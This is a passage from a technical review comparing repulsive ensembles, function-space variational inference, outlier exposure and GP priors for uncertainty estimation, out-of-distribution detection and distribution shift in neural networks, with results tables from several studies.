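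If $h$ stays fixed, the repulsive pair settles at 0.74 and 1.26, where pull and push balance. The standard deviation of the two outputs is then 0.26, which is better than the zero of two identical members but only about half the exact posterior's 0.5.

In this example, the ensemble members are pushed apart at a labelled input, which makes the ensemble less certain where it has data. The extra uncertainty at other inputs depends on how the model extrapolates. For straight lines through the origin, it doubles at $x = 4$, but there is no such guarantee for a deep network.

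### Clear gains on toy problems, mixed ones on images

D'Angelo and Fortuin compared their ensembles with HMC on a one-dimensional regression problem with 90 points in two clusters. Ordinary ensembles and weight-space repulsion missed the uncertainty between the clusters, while the function-space versions gave results close to HMC's. On a two-dimensional problem with five classes, their function-space ensembles were confident near the data and uncertain elsewhere, while f-SVGD was overconfident away from the data. Both comparisons are visual, but they agree with the earlier tests by Wang and colleagues.

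The image experiments used 50 small fully connected networks on FashionMNIST and 20 ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10, with MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Fortuin scored detection of these images by the entropy of the averaged prediction and by member disagreement. Disagreement measures how far the members' probabilities lie from their average, so it is zero when all members give the same probabilities, even if those are evenly split between the classes.

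| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST** | | | | |
| Ordinary ensemble | 91.12 | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.24 | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Repulsion between functions | 91.26 | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| f-SVGD | 89.88 | 0.013 | 0.956 | 0.975 |
| Varied weight penalties, no repulsion | 91.16 | 0.014 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
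| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary ensemble | 85.55 | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.90 | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between functions | 84.89 | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |
| f-SVGD | 84.51 | 0.049 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
| Varied weight penalties, no repulsion | 84.74 | 0.046 | 0.789 | 0.743 |

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 2.9% when the score was entropy. Disagreement between members was a better score for every method on this dataset, and with it repulsion cut the share only from 2.5% to 2.0%. Giving each member a different weight penalty, without repulsion, did just as well.

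On CIFAR-10, repulsion between functions lowered the AUROC for entropy from 0.843 to 0.791 but raised the AUROC for disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and the ECE improved from 0.049 to 0.044. The ordinary ensemble with entropy is still the best choice for detecting unfamiliar images, since it has the highest AUROC in the CIFAR-10 half of the table. Repulsion raised the ratio of disagreement on house numbers to disagreement on familiar images from 1.67 to 1.75, but it lowered the same ratio for entropy, the more useful score on CIFAR-10, from 2.24 to 1.97.

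The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak: an ensemble of 20 reached 85.6% accuracy, while a single ResNet-32 reached 92.5% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The function-space ensemble in the table trained with half the learning rate of the ordinary one, so repulsion was not the only difference. The result is good evidence that repulsion does not reliably improve detection, but poor evidence of how it affects well-trained networks.

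### Where the push acts

Steger and colleagues tested one explanation for the reversal. They observe that function-space particle methods often do worse than ordinary ensembles, and they attribute this to the choice of context points. Every member should confidently predict the label of a training image, so forcing members to disagree on training images creates uncertainty on familiar inputs, where a detector needs uncertainty to be low.

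Their method keeps one trained network, freezes everything except its last layer, and replaces that layer with ten linear heads. Each head acts as one ensemble member, and a function-space term pushes the heads' predictions apart on a chosen set of images. The base network for the CIFAR-10 experiments was a Wide ResNet-28-10. In the table below, the unfamiliar images are photographs of places, which no method saw in training:

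| Method | Where the push acts | ECE | AUROC, places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | no push | 0.023 | 90.0 |
| Ten heads | no push | 0.010 | 91.1 |
| Ten heads | CIFAR-10 training images | 0.057 | 44.7 |
| Ten heads | CIFAR-100 images | 0.037 | 91.5 |
| Ten heads | Tiny ImageNet images | 0.016 | 91.6 |
| Ten heads | training images with shuffled patches | 0.006 | 85.9 |
| Five full networks | no push | 0.008 | 90.9 |

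The row for training images is the clearest evidence that forced disagreement can do harm. The AUROC was below 50%, which means the heads disagreed more about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. The ECE was also almost six times that of heads that were not pushed to disagree.

Training the heads to disagree on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of many kinds of object, or on CIFAR-100 images avoided the damage. But when the familiar data were CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC by only about half a point over heads that weren't trained to disagree. The gain was much larger when the familiar data were CIFAR-100. Training the heads to disagree on Tiny ImageNet images then raised the AUROC against house numbers from 85.9% to 94.3%, while the ensemble of five full networks reached 82.3%. The full ensemble was still more accurate (83.3% against 80.5%) and better calibrated (an ECE of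 0.017 against 0.041).

Shuffling patches of the training images destroys the shapes in them and needs no outside data. Steger and colleagues present the shuffled images as a substitute of similar quality for outside data, but their CIFAR-10 results do not support that claim for out-of-distribution detection. With the smaller of the two patch sizes, shown in the table, the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 92.6% without a push toward disagreement to 77.9% with it, although calibration improved. On CIFAR-100, shuffling improved detection of images of places and barely changed detection of house numbers.

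Repulsion had a more consistent benefit in separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. One experiment trained ensembles on clean digits mixed with artificial digits that could belong to two classes, then tested whether disagreement between members could separate the ambiguous digits from images of clothing and foreign characters. The AUROC was 93.9% for five full networks and 96.2% for ten heads without repulsion. Applying repulsion to the heads on handwritten letters raised it to 99.5%, and applying it on images with finely shuffled patches raised it to 99.1%, but applying it on the training digits lowered it to 95.4%. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be most useful for this task, because an ambiguous digit and a shoe can both produce an even spread of probability.

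Pushing the heads' weights apart made almost no difference on any test, so even in a single linear layer, distance between weights is a poor substitute for distance between predictions.

### A weight penalty does most of the work

Deng and colleagues make an ensemble Bayesian by a different route. They treat its members as samples that define a Gaussian process. The mean function is the members' average output $m(x)$, and the covariance is

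$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(g_i(x) - m(x)\big)\big(g_i(x') - m(x')\big)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $g_i$ is the output of member $i$, $M$ is the number of members and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Training then maximises a function-space ELBO with a GP prior, as in fBNN, but with a closed-form KL divergence, as in FSVI.

The KL term does not explicitly push the members apart, but it stops them from collapsing onto the same prediction. Suppose a single output has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the members' predictions average 0. The divergence is 0.32 nats if their variance is 0.25, and 1.81 nats if it is 0.01. The KL term therefore penalizes agreement wherever the labels do not require it. On a one-dimensional problem, the fitted ensemble resembled the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, while the ordinary ensemble was overconfident.

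On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues found that the KL term alone did not control the size of the weights in residual networks, so they added an ordinary weight penalty. The scores for ensembles of ten show how much each ingredient contributes:

| Ensemble of ten | ResNet-20 accuracy (%) | NLL | ResNet-56 accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no weight penalty | 93.43 | 0.214 | 94.04 | 0.197 |
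| Function-space KL only | 93.71 | 0.196 | 94.24 | 0.195 |
| Ordinary, with weight penalty | 94.58 | 0.166 | 95.56 | 0.146 |
| Both | 94.67 | 0.164 | 95.55 | 0.148 |

The weight penalty added more than a point of accuracy. With the penalty in place, the function-space term changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point and NLL by 0.002. In this experiment, a familiar weight-space method produced nearly all the improvement expected from function-space regularisation.

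The lack of a direct penalty on the weights may also help explain the drop in accuracy that D'Angelo and Fortuin saw on CIFAR-10. Their function-space update replaces the weight prior with an estimated prior on the outputs for one batch, which may restrain a residual network too weakly. They did not test this, but adding a weight penalty to their update would be a simple way to do so.

Deng and colleagues report clearer benefits on unfamiliar and corrupted images. When they mixed CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers and counted every prediction on a house number as wrong, their method made fewer mistakes among its high-confidence predictions. It also had lower ECE than the ordinary ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These gains are more interesting than the accuracy scores because they remained when the method was compared with the ensemble that had a weight penalty.

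### Why forced disagreement can hurt accurate networks

An ensemble's loss on an image depends on the average probability that its members give to the correct label. If two members both give it 99%, the loss is 0.01. If training them to disagree lowers one of them to 60%, the average falls to 79.5% and the loss rises to 0.23. But if both members are badly wrong and give the correct label 10%, the loss is 2.3. If training them to disagree then moves them to 2% and 50%, the average rises to 26% and the loss falls to 1.35.

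Disagreement therefore helps on images that the members get wrong and hurts on images that they get right. A large network gets nearly all of its training images right, so making members disagree on those images can help very little. Steger and colleagues cite earlier work by Abe and colleagues and by Jeffares and colleagues for the same conclusion, that enforcing diversity on training data inflates uncertainty where independently trained networks would be rightly confident. Small networks make more mistakes and so can benefit more, which fits the better results on toy problems and on FashionMNIST.

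Another way to add spread is to replace each member with a small BNN, so that the ensemble covers the area around each peak as well as the peak itself. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares such ensembles with ordinary ones. The ensembles of BNNs did better on out-of-distribution measures, but the ordinary ones did better on familiar data once the ensembles were large enough. The FSVI ensemble on CIFAR-10 looked like an exception, since it improved detection without losing accuracy. But that comparison covered only one ensemble size, and the 2025 result concerns what happens as ensembles grow.

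Ordinary ensembles are still the standard comparison in applied work. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, train networks to separate real events, such as exploding stars, from artefacts in telescope images. They treat dropout and deep ensembles as the standard ways to measure uncertainty and propose a hybrid that needs less computation and uses the two networks their training method already requires. The hybrid's calibration was competitive with that of ensembles needing much more computation.

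## Do the gains come from the inference, the prior or extra data?

Function-space methods improve OOD detection most when their context points are real images from a related data set. The baselines in the same comparisons get no such images, and ordinary networks and deep ensembles also improve a lot when given them. The prior matters too, because context images help only if the prior assigns high uncertainty to them. In the few experiments that hold the prior and the data roughly fixed, the choice of inference seems to have a smaller effect.

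### Real images as context points

Rudner and colleagues ran FSVI twice on each image data set, once with plain images and once with real ones (KMNIST or CIFAR-100). Neither real set overlaps with the images used to test OOD detection.

| Training data | Method and context images | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FSVI, plain images | 93.13 | 0.012 | 96.23 on MNIST, 95.02 on notMNIST |
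| FashionMNIST | FSVI, KMNIST | 93.48 | 0.010 | 99.80 on MNIST, 97.26 on notMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI, plain images | 93.35 | 0.034 | 94.76 on SVHN |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI, CIFAR-100 | 93.57 | 0.026 | 98.07 on SVHN |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble, none | 95.13 | 0.019 | 98.04 on SVHN |

On CIFAR-10, using real images instead of plain ones cut FSVI's share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.2% to 1.9%. This brought a single FSVI network level with a deep ensemble, which had been far ahead. The ensemble still had better accuracy and calibration.

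The gain on FashionMNIST depended on the out-of-distribution dataset. Wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on MNIST, but only from 5.0% to 2.7% on notMNIST. A likely reason is that the network had learned to be uncertain about the Japanese characters in KMNIST, which are pale handwritten strokes on a black background, like MNIST's digits, whereas notMNIST shows printed letters.

### The same images under different priors

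Cinquin and Bamler gave KMNIST context images to three function-space methods with the same architecture. The scores are the accuracy of the best entropy threshold, first with noise images as context points and then with KMNIST:

| Method | Prior | FashionMNIST, noise | FashionMNIST, KMNIST | MNIST, noise | MNIST, KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSVI | GP | 0.853 | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.980 |
| fBNN | GP | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.894 | 0.891 |
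| FSVI | Weights | 0.802 | 0.779 | 0.887 | 0.893 |

For GFSVI on FashionMNIST, mistakes fell from 147 to 3 per thousand images. The entropy of its predictions was close to zero on clothes and close to the ten-class maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, on digits. However, two measures got worse on familiar images: the ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.042 and the average log-likelihood fell from −0.260 to −0.294.

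The same images did not improve FSVI, although they had nearly eliminated its errors on MNIST in the original study. The prior probably explains the difference. At a context point, the KL term pulls the network's predictions towards the prior. A GP with a common kernel gives every class score a large variance at any image, so sampled networks give different predictions for it. A prior over weights has this effect only if its variances are large enough. Cinquin and Bamler chose FSVI's prior scale by the expected log-likelihood on held-out familiar images. This score penalises differences between sampled networks, so it may have favoured a narrow prior. Rudner and colleagues deliberately chose priors with high uncertainty at the context points. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the rerun also failed to reproduce FSVI's results with synthetic images, so a difference in implementation could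 also be the cause.

A GP prior was not enough either. On MNIST, fBNN detected out-of-distribution inputs no better with KMNIST images than with noise, and its classification accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.3%. GFSVI's accuracy was 99.1% with the same images and the same kind of prior. Part of this difference probably comes from the inference, because fBNN estimates its gradients from samples while GFSVI uses a formula.

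### Outlier exposure, the non-Bayesian counterpart

Context images do much the same job as outlier exposure, which *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced for ordinary networks. The training objective adds a second term to the classification loss:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, w)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim O}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p(c \mid x', w)\Big].$$

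Here $O$ is a set of auxiliary images, $C$ the number of classes and $\lambda$ the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, it is 1.52 for a 95% to 5% prediction on an auxiliary image and 0.69 for an even split. The auxiliary images must be separate from the test images, and the hope is that the network also becomes uncertain about kinds of images that were not in its training data.

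Like outlier exposure, FSVI uses a batch of labelled images, a batch of unlabelled ones, and a penalty on the unlabelled ones that is small when the averaged prediction is uncertain. But the two methods produce different kinds of uncertainty. If FSVI matches a wide prior at a context image in a two-class problem, most sampled networks are fairly confident but half favour each class, so the uncertainty is largely epistemic. Outlier exposure trains a single network to give each class 50%, so its uncertainty is all aleatoric. Most of the image comparisons use total entropy as the detection score, which does not distinguish the two cases.

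Context images and the auxiliary data used in outlier exposure also have similar requirements. According to *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024), the auxiliary set has to be diverse enough to cover the unfamiliar inputs and must contain no familiar ones. Context images that included unlabelled clothes would likewise teach a FashionMNIST network to be uncertain about clothes. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the heavy reliance on natural outliers as a limitation of outlier exposure and generates artificial ones instead, using HMC to sample outliers in the network's feature space, not to sample weights.

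Noise-contrastive priors need no outside images. The method makes outliers by adding random noise to the training inputs, and trains the network to give a wide predictive distribution at these altered inputs. This assumes that a network that is uncertain just outside the data will also be uncertain further away. The method suits problems with a few numerical features, where a small change in any direction soon takes an input outside the data. Adding noise to a photograph mostly gives a noisy photograph of the same object, which is closer to distribution shift than to an unfamiliar class.

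### What happens when the baselines get extra images

Neither Rudner and colleagues nor Cinquin and Bamler gave auxiliary images to their weight-space baselines, and Rudner and colleagues gave none to their deep ensemble. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave several weight-space methods and a deep ensemble a downscaled copy of ImageNet as auxiliary data. They suspected that BNNs perform worse than outlier exposure simply because BNNs never see outliers in training.

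Bayesian inference needs a likelihood for the auxiliary images, so Kristiadi and colleagues tried four. The simplest adds a "none of the above" class and labels every auxiliary image with it. The second and third use a target that spreads the probability evenly over the classes, either with one likelihood for all images or with a separate one for the auxiliary images. The last reinterprets the outlier exposure loss as a likelihood by treating each auxiliary image as if it appeared in the data once with every possible label.

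The scores below are false-positive rates, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. The threshold is set so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of one group, and the rate is the percentage of the other group that it misclassifies, so lower is better. The ordinary network used outlier exposure, and all the other methods used the extra class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no extra images | CIFAR-10, extra images | CIFAR-100, no extra images | CIFAR-100, extra images |
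|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 52.4 | 22.8 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 47.4 |
| MFVI on the last layer | 36.5 | 28.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 |
| BNN sampled with a mini-batch version of HMC | 60.3 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 43.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 17.0 | 73.3 | 44.4 |

Every method improved with the images, which usually mattered more than the inference. On CIFAR-10 they lowered the ordinary network's rate by about 30 points. The Laplace approximation's rate was 1 point higher than the ordinary network's without the images and 3 points lower with them. Adding the images shrank the ensemble's lead over the ordinary network from 20 points to 6. On CIFAR-100 Bayesian inference helped more, but only with the images. The sampled BNN was 11 points better than the ordinary network with them and no better without them.

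The images made some other results worse. The extra class lowered the accuracy of the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 94.0% and raised the ECE of the sampled BNN from 0.017 to 0.062. The ensemble's ECE rose only slightly, from 0.045 to 0.048.

Kristiadi and colleagues also replaced ImageNet with noise made by shuffling, blurring and rescaling the training images. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 52.4 to 31.0 for the ordinary network and from 53.6 to 26.4 for the Laplace approximation, roughly three quarters of the gain from real images. This weakens even the comparisons in which FSVI and GFSVI used only synthetic context points, since their baselines trained on no synthetic images. An ordinary network with outlier exposure on plain-colour images would have been a fairer baseline for FSVI, and might well have detected house numbers better than one trained without outlier exposure.

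Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, derive a likelihood for outliers from the way people build data sets. Suppose $S$ annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that one annotator chooses class $c$, then

$$p(\text{rejected} \mid x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)^S.$$

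Suppose there are two classes and an image is kept only when all ten annotators agree. An image that each annotator is equally likely to label either way is rejected 99.8% of the time, and one that each annotator labels "cat" with a probability of 95% is rejected 40% of the time. An auxiliary image counts as rejected, so it raises the posterior probability of networks that spread their predicted probability across the classes for that image. Wang and Aitchison argue that this spread should be aleatoric, because someone who has to call a radio a cat or a dog can only answer at random, and more data about the radio would not help.

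They tested the idea on a Wide ResNet, again with shrunken ImageNet images as outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the AUROC against house numbers was 90.4% for a sampled BNN without outliers, 93.3% for ordinary outlier exposure and 97.3% for the BNN with the new likelihood. With CIFAR-100, the three scores were 81.0%, 77.9% and 89.7%. Combining Bayesian averaging with outliers beat either one alone. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained with the new likelihood, so some of the gain may come from the likelihood rather than the averaging.

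Kristiadi and colleagues and Wang and Aitchison worked entirely in weight space, so there is no direct comparison of FSVI or GFSVI with an ensemble given the same extra images. The closest evidence is that FSVI with CIFAR-100 images only matched an ensemble that had no extra images. Kristiadi and colleagues found that extra images roughly halved an ensemble's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, so an ensemble with CIFAR-100 images would probably beat a single FSVI network.

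### Can the choice of images express a prior?

Rudner and colleagues defend their context images as part of the model. A prior over functions has to apply to some region of inputs, and for photographs nobody can define that region with lower and upper limits, so they use a collection of images instead. They add that unlabelled data are abundant in practice, and suggest ImageNet, a small but varied set such as CIFAR-100, or anything else related to the task. Bayesian modellers may use whatever they know before they see the labels, and it is reasonable for that to include knowing that similar inputs might turn up and that they would be unsure how to label them.

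This defence is convincing for somebody who wants a good detector and has suitable images. Not everyone has such images, and Kristiadi and colleagues mention medical analysis as a field where it is unclear how to obtain outliers for training. The defence also does not make the comparison with other methods fair, because an ensemble can use the same knowledge through outlier exposure.

The exact posterior depends only on the prior and the labelled data, so under a fixed prior over weights, exact inference would give the same predictions with or without the unlabelled CIFAR-100 images. FSVI's AUROC nevertheless rose from 94.8% to 98.1% with them, so the images must have changed the approximation. Possibly the exact posterior is uncertain about house numbers, and the approximation loses that uncertainty unless the KL term covers similar images. The context images then bring the approximation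 closer to the posterior, which is a true gain in inference. But the exact posterior may instead be fairly confident about house numbers, and the context images and the heavy weight on the KL term may force an uncertainty that the model does not imply. In that case FSVI is a form of outlier exposure. Running HMC with the same network and prior, and measuring its entropy on house numbers, would distinguish between these explanations.

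Calling the images part of the prior removes the difficulty only if the prior actually changes with them. Kristiadi and colleagues decided against treating the outlier term as a log-prior, partly because a prior that depends on data is controversial. Like Wang and Aitchison, they use likelihoods that count the outliers as observations, which avoids the problem because observations are supposed to change the posterior.

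### The kernel decides where a posterior is uncertain

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even the exact posterior can be certain about unfamiliar inputs. Better inference may therefore not be enough, and extra data such as context images may be needed. In their thought experiment, a model contains only two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations reveal which one is right, and the model is then certain everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the data. Epistemic uncertainty stays high away from the data only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

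GPs show how this depends on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the formula for a GP's posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ as

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the numbers $\beta_i$ depend on them and on $x_*$. Suppose that the prior variance $k(x_*, x_*)$ is the same everywhere and that the kernel falls with distance. The sum is then large where many training inputs are close by and vanishes far from all of them. It behaves like an estimate of the density of the training data, and the variance is roughly a constant minus that density. This is the behaviour that OOD detection needs.

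The squared-exponential kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2)$, meets both conditions. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network meets neither. For one hidden layer, no biases, two-dimensional inputs and a convenient scale for the weights, it is

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. Its prior variance is $\|x\|^2$, which is small near the origin and grows with distance from it. One training input at $(1, 0)$ with a noise variance of 0.1 gives these values:

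| New input | Squared-exponential: prior variance | Squared-exponential: posterior variance | ReLU: prior variance | ReLU: posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0.2) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 9 | 0.82 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1.00 | 9 | 8.17 |

With the ReLU kernel, the model is more certain at $(0, 0.2)$ than at the input it trained on, even though $(0, 0.2)$ lies in a different direction and the model has learned almost nothing about it. The variance is low there only because every function in the prior is close to zero near the origin. A detector with a threshold on this variance would accept $(0, 0.2)$ as familiar. After the usual standardisation, a nearly uniform grey image with pixels close to the average value is also near the origin, so the same fault could affect it.

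D'Angelo and Henning compared the squared-exponential kernel with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network on data from two clusters in a plane. The uncertainty followed the shape of the clusters only under the squared-exponential kernel. When they sampled ReLU networks of moderate width with HMC, the uncertainty resembled that of the matching infinite network, so poor approximation cannot explain why it failed to follow the clusters. Changing the architecture helped. Networks with a cosine activation, whose kernel is close to the squared-exponential one, had uncertainty much like that of the squared-exponential GP. The weight prior also mattered. In a one-dimensional regression, HMC with two different scalings of the weight variances fitted the data well both times but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

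D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of failure in high dimensions in an experiment on digits. They trained an exact GP for an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images to separate pairs of digits. One test digit had a much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain garment, so the example proves that such inversions occur but gives little evidence of how often.

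The argument has two limits. First, the link between variance and data density is weak for images, because density estimates of this kind get worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. A squared-exponential kernel on raw pixels therefore doesn't ensure good out-of-distribution detection either, which may be why GFSVI needed KMNIST images to become an excellent detector despite its GP prior. Second, the BNNs that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with HMC detected unfamiliar images well, so standard networks can have useful uncertainty in practice even though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

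### A prior that predicts well may detect badly

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good prediction and good out-of-distribution detection can conflict. They fitted two GPs to periodic data from a limited range, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel. The periodic prior gave the data about 58 times as much probability density as the squared-exponential prior. The periodic GP's average squared error on test data was 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential GP, although the margins of error overlap. But the periodic GP's uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because the values of a periodic function over one cycle determine it everywhere. The squared-exponential GP became uncertain as soon as the data ended, so it was better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

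They trace the conflict to a PAC-Bayes bound from learning theory, which bounds the error on new data using the sum of the training error and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. A narrow prior that already favours the right kind of function keeps the divergence small. Out-of-distribution detection needs a broad prior, which makes the divergence larger because the data have to rule out many more functions.

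How much this matters depends on the purpose. If the pattern continues, the periodic GP's confident forecasts outside the data are correct, and its only failing is that its uncertainty doesn't show when an input is new. Predicting well and detecting new inputs are harder to reconcile for an image classifier, because a prior that made it uncertain about everything far from the training images would also make it uncertain about blurred pictures of familiar classes.

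Finite-network methods that impose a GP prior also need a region in which to impose it. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a tanh network of 3,000 neurons whose weight prior was built to imitate a GP. Functions drawn from this prior resembled GP draws only inside the chosen region. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing such a region to training on outliers, because both require the modeller to decide in advance where unfamiliar inputs will lie. They do not consider this a defect, because in their view Bayesian inference was never meant to detect outliers.

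They also suggest a check that does not rely on a chosen set of outliers. One can draw inputs at random, keep those the model is most certain about, and see whether they resemble the training data. On a toy problem with a squared-exponential kernel, they did. A classifier that was certain about unrecognisable images would fail this check, whatever its AUROC on house numbers.

### Separating the three causes

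An experiment that separates inference, prior and data would change one at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Versions to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Network, weight prior, weight on the KL term, training images | MFVI, FSVI and HMC |
| Prior | Network, inference, training images | A standard weight prior, and one tuned to imitate a GP |
| Extra images | Network, inference, prior | None, synthetic and real, for every method |

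Weight-space methods and ensembles would receive the extra images through outlier exposure or one of the likelihoods for outliers. FSVI needs context points in every run, so its "no extra images" version would draw them only from the training inputs. The KL weight has to be equal because FSVI's published objective makes it hundreds of times larger than in the ELBO. The experiment should cover all the combinations, since the KMNIST results suggest that images and priors interact. The tests need some unfamiliar images that resemble the auxiliary ones and some that do not. HMC limits the size of the network, but a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST would be enough to show whether FSVI's uncertainty comes from the posterior.

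Parts of this grid have been tested. On the linear regression benchmark of Burt and colleagues, which uses the same prior and data for all methods, the approximations in function-space inference moved the result away from the exact posterior. In the 2026 comparison of implicit processes, where fBNN and MFVI appear to have had similar priors, fBNN had better NLL on FashionMNIST but MFVI had better ECE. These results are consistent with function-space inference increasing the probability assigned to the correct label, but they don't suggest that it improves every metric.

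*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares HMC with mean-field inference on the same architectures, using small regression networks trained on part of a function's range and tested on the rest. With wide ReLU networks, neither method showed the expected rise in uncertainty on the unseen part, so sampling the posterior more faithfully was not enough to produce it. The activation function had a large effect on accuracy there. In wide networks, HMC had much smaller errors with ReLU than with the alternative activation. Both findings fit D'Angelo and Henning's argument that the architecture, through the prior it induces, shapes behaviour away from the data.

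*VIKING* (2025) stays in weight space but fits a Gaussian with correlations between all the weights. It does this on networks of up to 21.7 million parameters and reports good results on several OOD detection tasks. A strong weight-space approximation like this belongs beside MFVI in the inference row of the grid. If a function-space method beats only MFVI, which treats the weights as independent, its lead may come from the correlations MFVI leaves out.

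## Does it help when the data shift?

On shifted images, function-space methods have shown small gains in accuracy, mostly within the margin of error, and clearer gains in log-likelihood. They have not reliably beaten deep ensembles, and on one realistic medical task MFVI did better. More accurate inference may not help, because BNNs sampled with HMC do worse than ordinary networks on many corrupted images. The main cause seems to be weights that the training data never constrain, and changing the prior addresses this more directly than approximating the posterior more closely.

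### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Rudner and colleagues trained networks on upright MNIST digits and tested them on digits rotated by increasing angles. FSVI's Brier score worsened the least of the four models compared, and its predictive entropy was clearly the highest.

They read the Brier score as a measure of accuracy, but it also depends on confidence. Suppose two models each get half of the rotated digits right in a two-class problem. If one always assigns 95% probability to its answer, its average Brier score is 0.91. If the other always assigns 60%, its score is 0.52, which is better because lower scores are better. FSVI may therefore have recognised no more rotated digits than the others and still scored better by being less confident. That would be useful, but a smaller achievement than staying accurate.

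The test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs does measure accuracy. It used the second-mildest level of corruptions such as noise and blur:

| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Standard error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 93.13 | 76.12 | 0.51 |
| Single ordinary network | 93.19 | 78.87 | 1.39 |
| MFVI | 89.98 | 79.36 | 1.35 |
| Dropout | 93.55 | 80.13 | 1.37 |
| FSVI, plain context images | 93.35 | 80.81 | 0.43 |
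| FSVI, CIFAR-100 context images | 93.57 | 81.20 | 0.42 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.13 | 81.22 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble of FSVI networks | 95.19 | 81.35 | 0.48 |

With plain context images, FSVI was 1.9 points ahead of the ordinary network and 1.5 points ahead of MFVI. The standard errors of these differences are about 1.5 and 1.4 points, so either lead could be due to chance. FSVI and the deep ensemble are also too close to rank, and only SWAG is clearly behind.

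FSVI finished ahead of MFVI on the corrupted photographs only because it started more than three points higher on the clean ones. MFVI lost the least to the corruptions, at 10.6 points, compared with 12.5 for FSVI, 13.9 for the deep ensemble and 14.3 for the ordinary network. Rudner and colleagues give no ECE or NLL for the corrupted photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about calibration under shift.

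### Retina scans from another country

Rudner and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on scans of patients in the United States to distinguish sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, from mild and healthy cases. They then tested the networks on scans that clinics in India had taken with cheaper but more modern devices.

The test used selective prediction, in which the network refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor and handles the rest. For a referral rate of 50%, the evaluator removes the half of the scans with the highest predictive uncertainty and scores the network on the remainder. If the uncertainty is informative, the mistakes are mostly among the removed scans, and the score rises with the referral rate.

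Out of 1,000 Indian scans, an ordinary network gets about 138 wrong. Referring the 500 it is least sure about leaves 62 mistakes among the rest, compared with about 69 if the 500 were chosen at random, so its uncertainty is barely better than chance at finding mistakes. FSVI makes 124 mistakes before referral and about 47 after. MFVI makes 159 before referral, the most of the three, but only about 40 after.

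The next table gives the AUROC for the diagnosis itself, which is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. The ensembles have three members.

| Method | US, no referral | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, no referral | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
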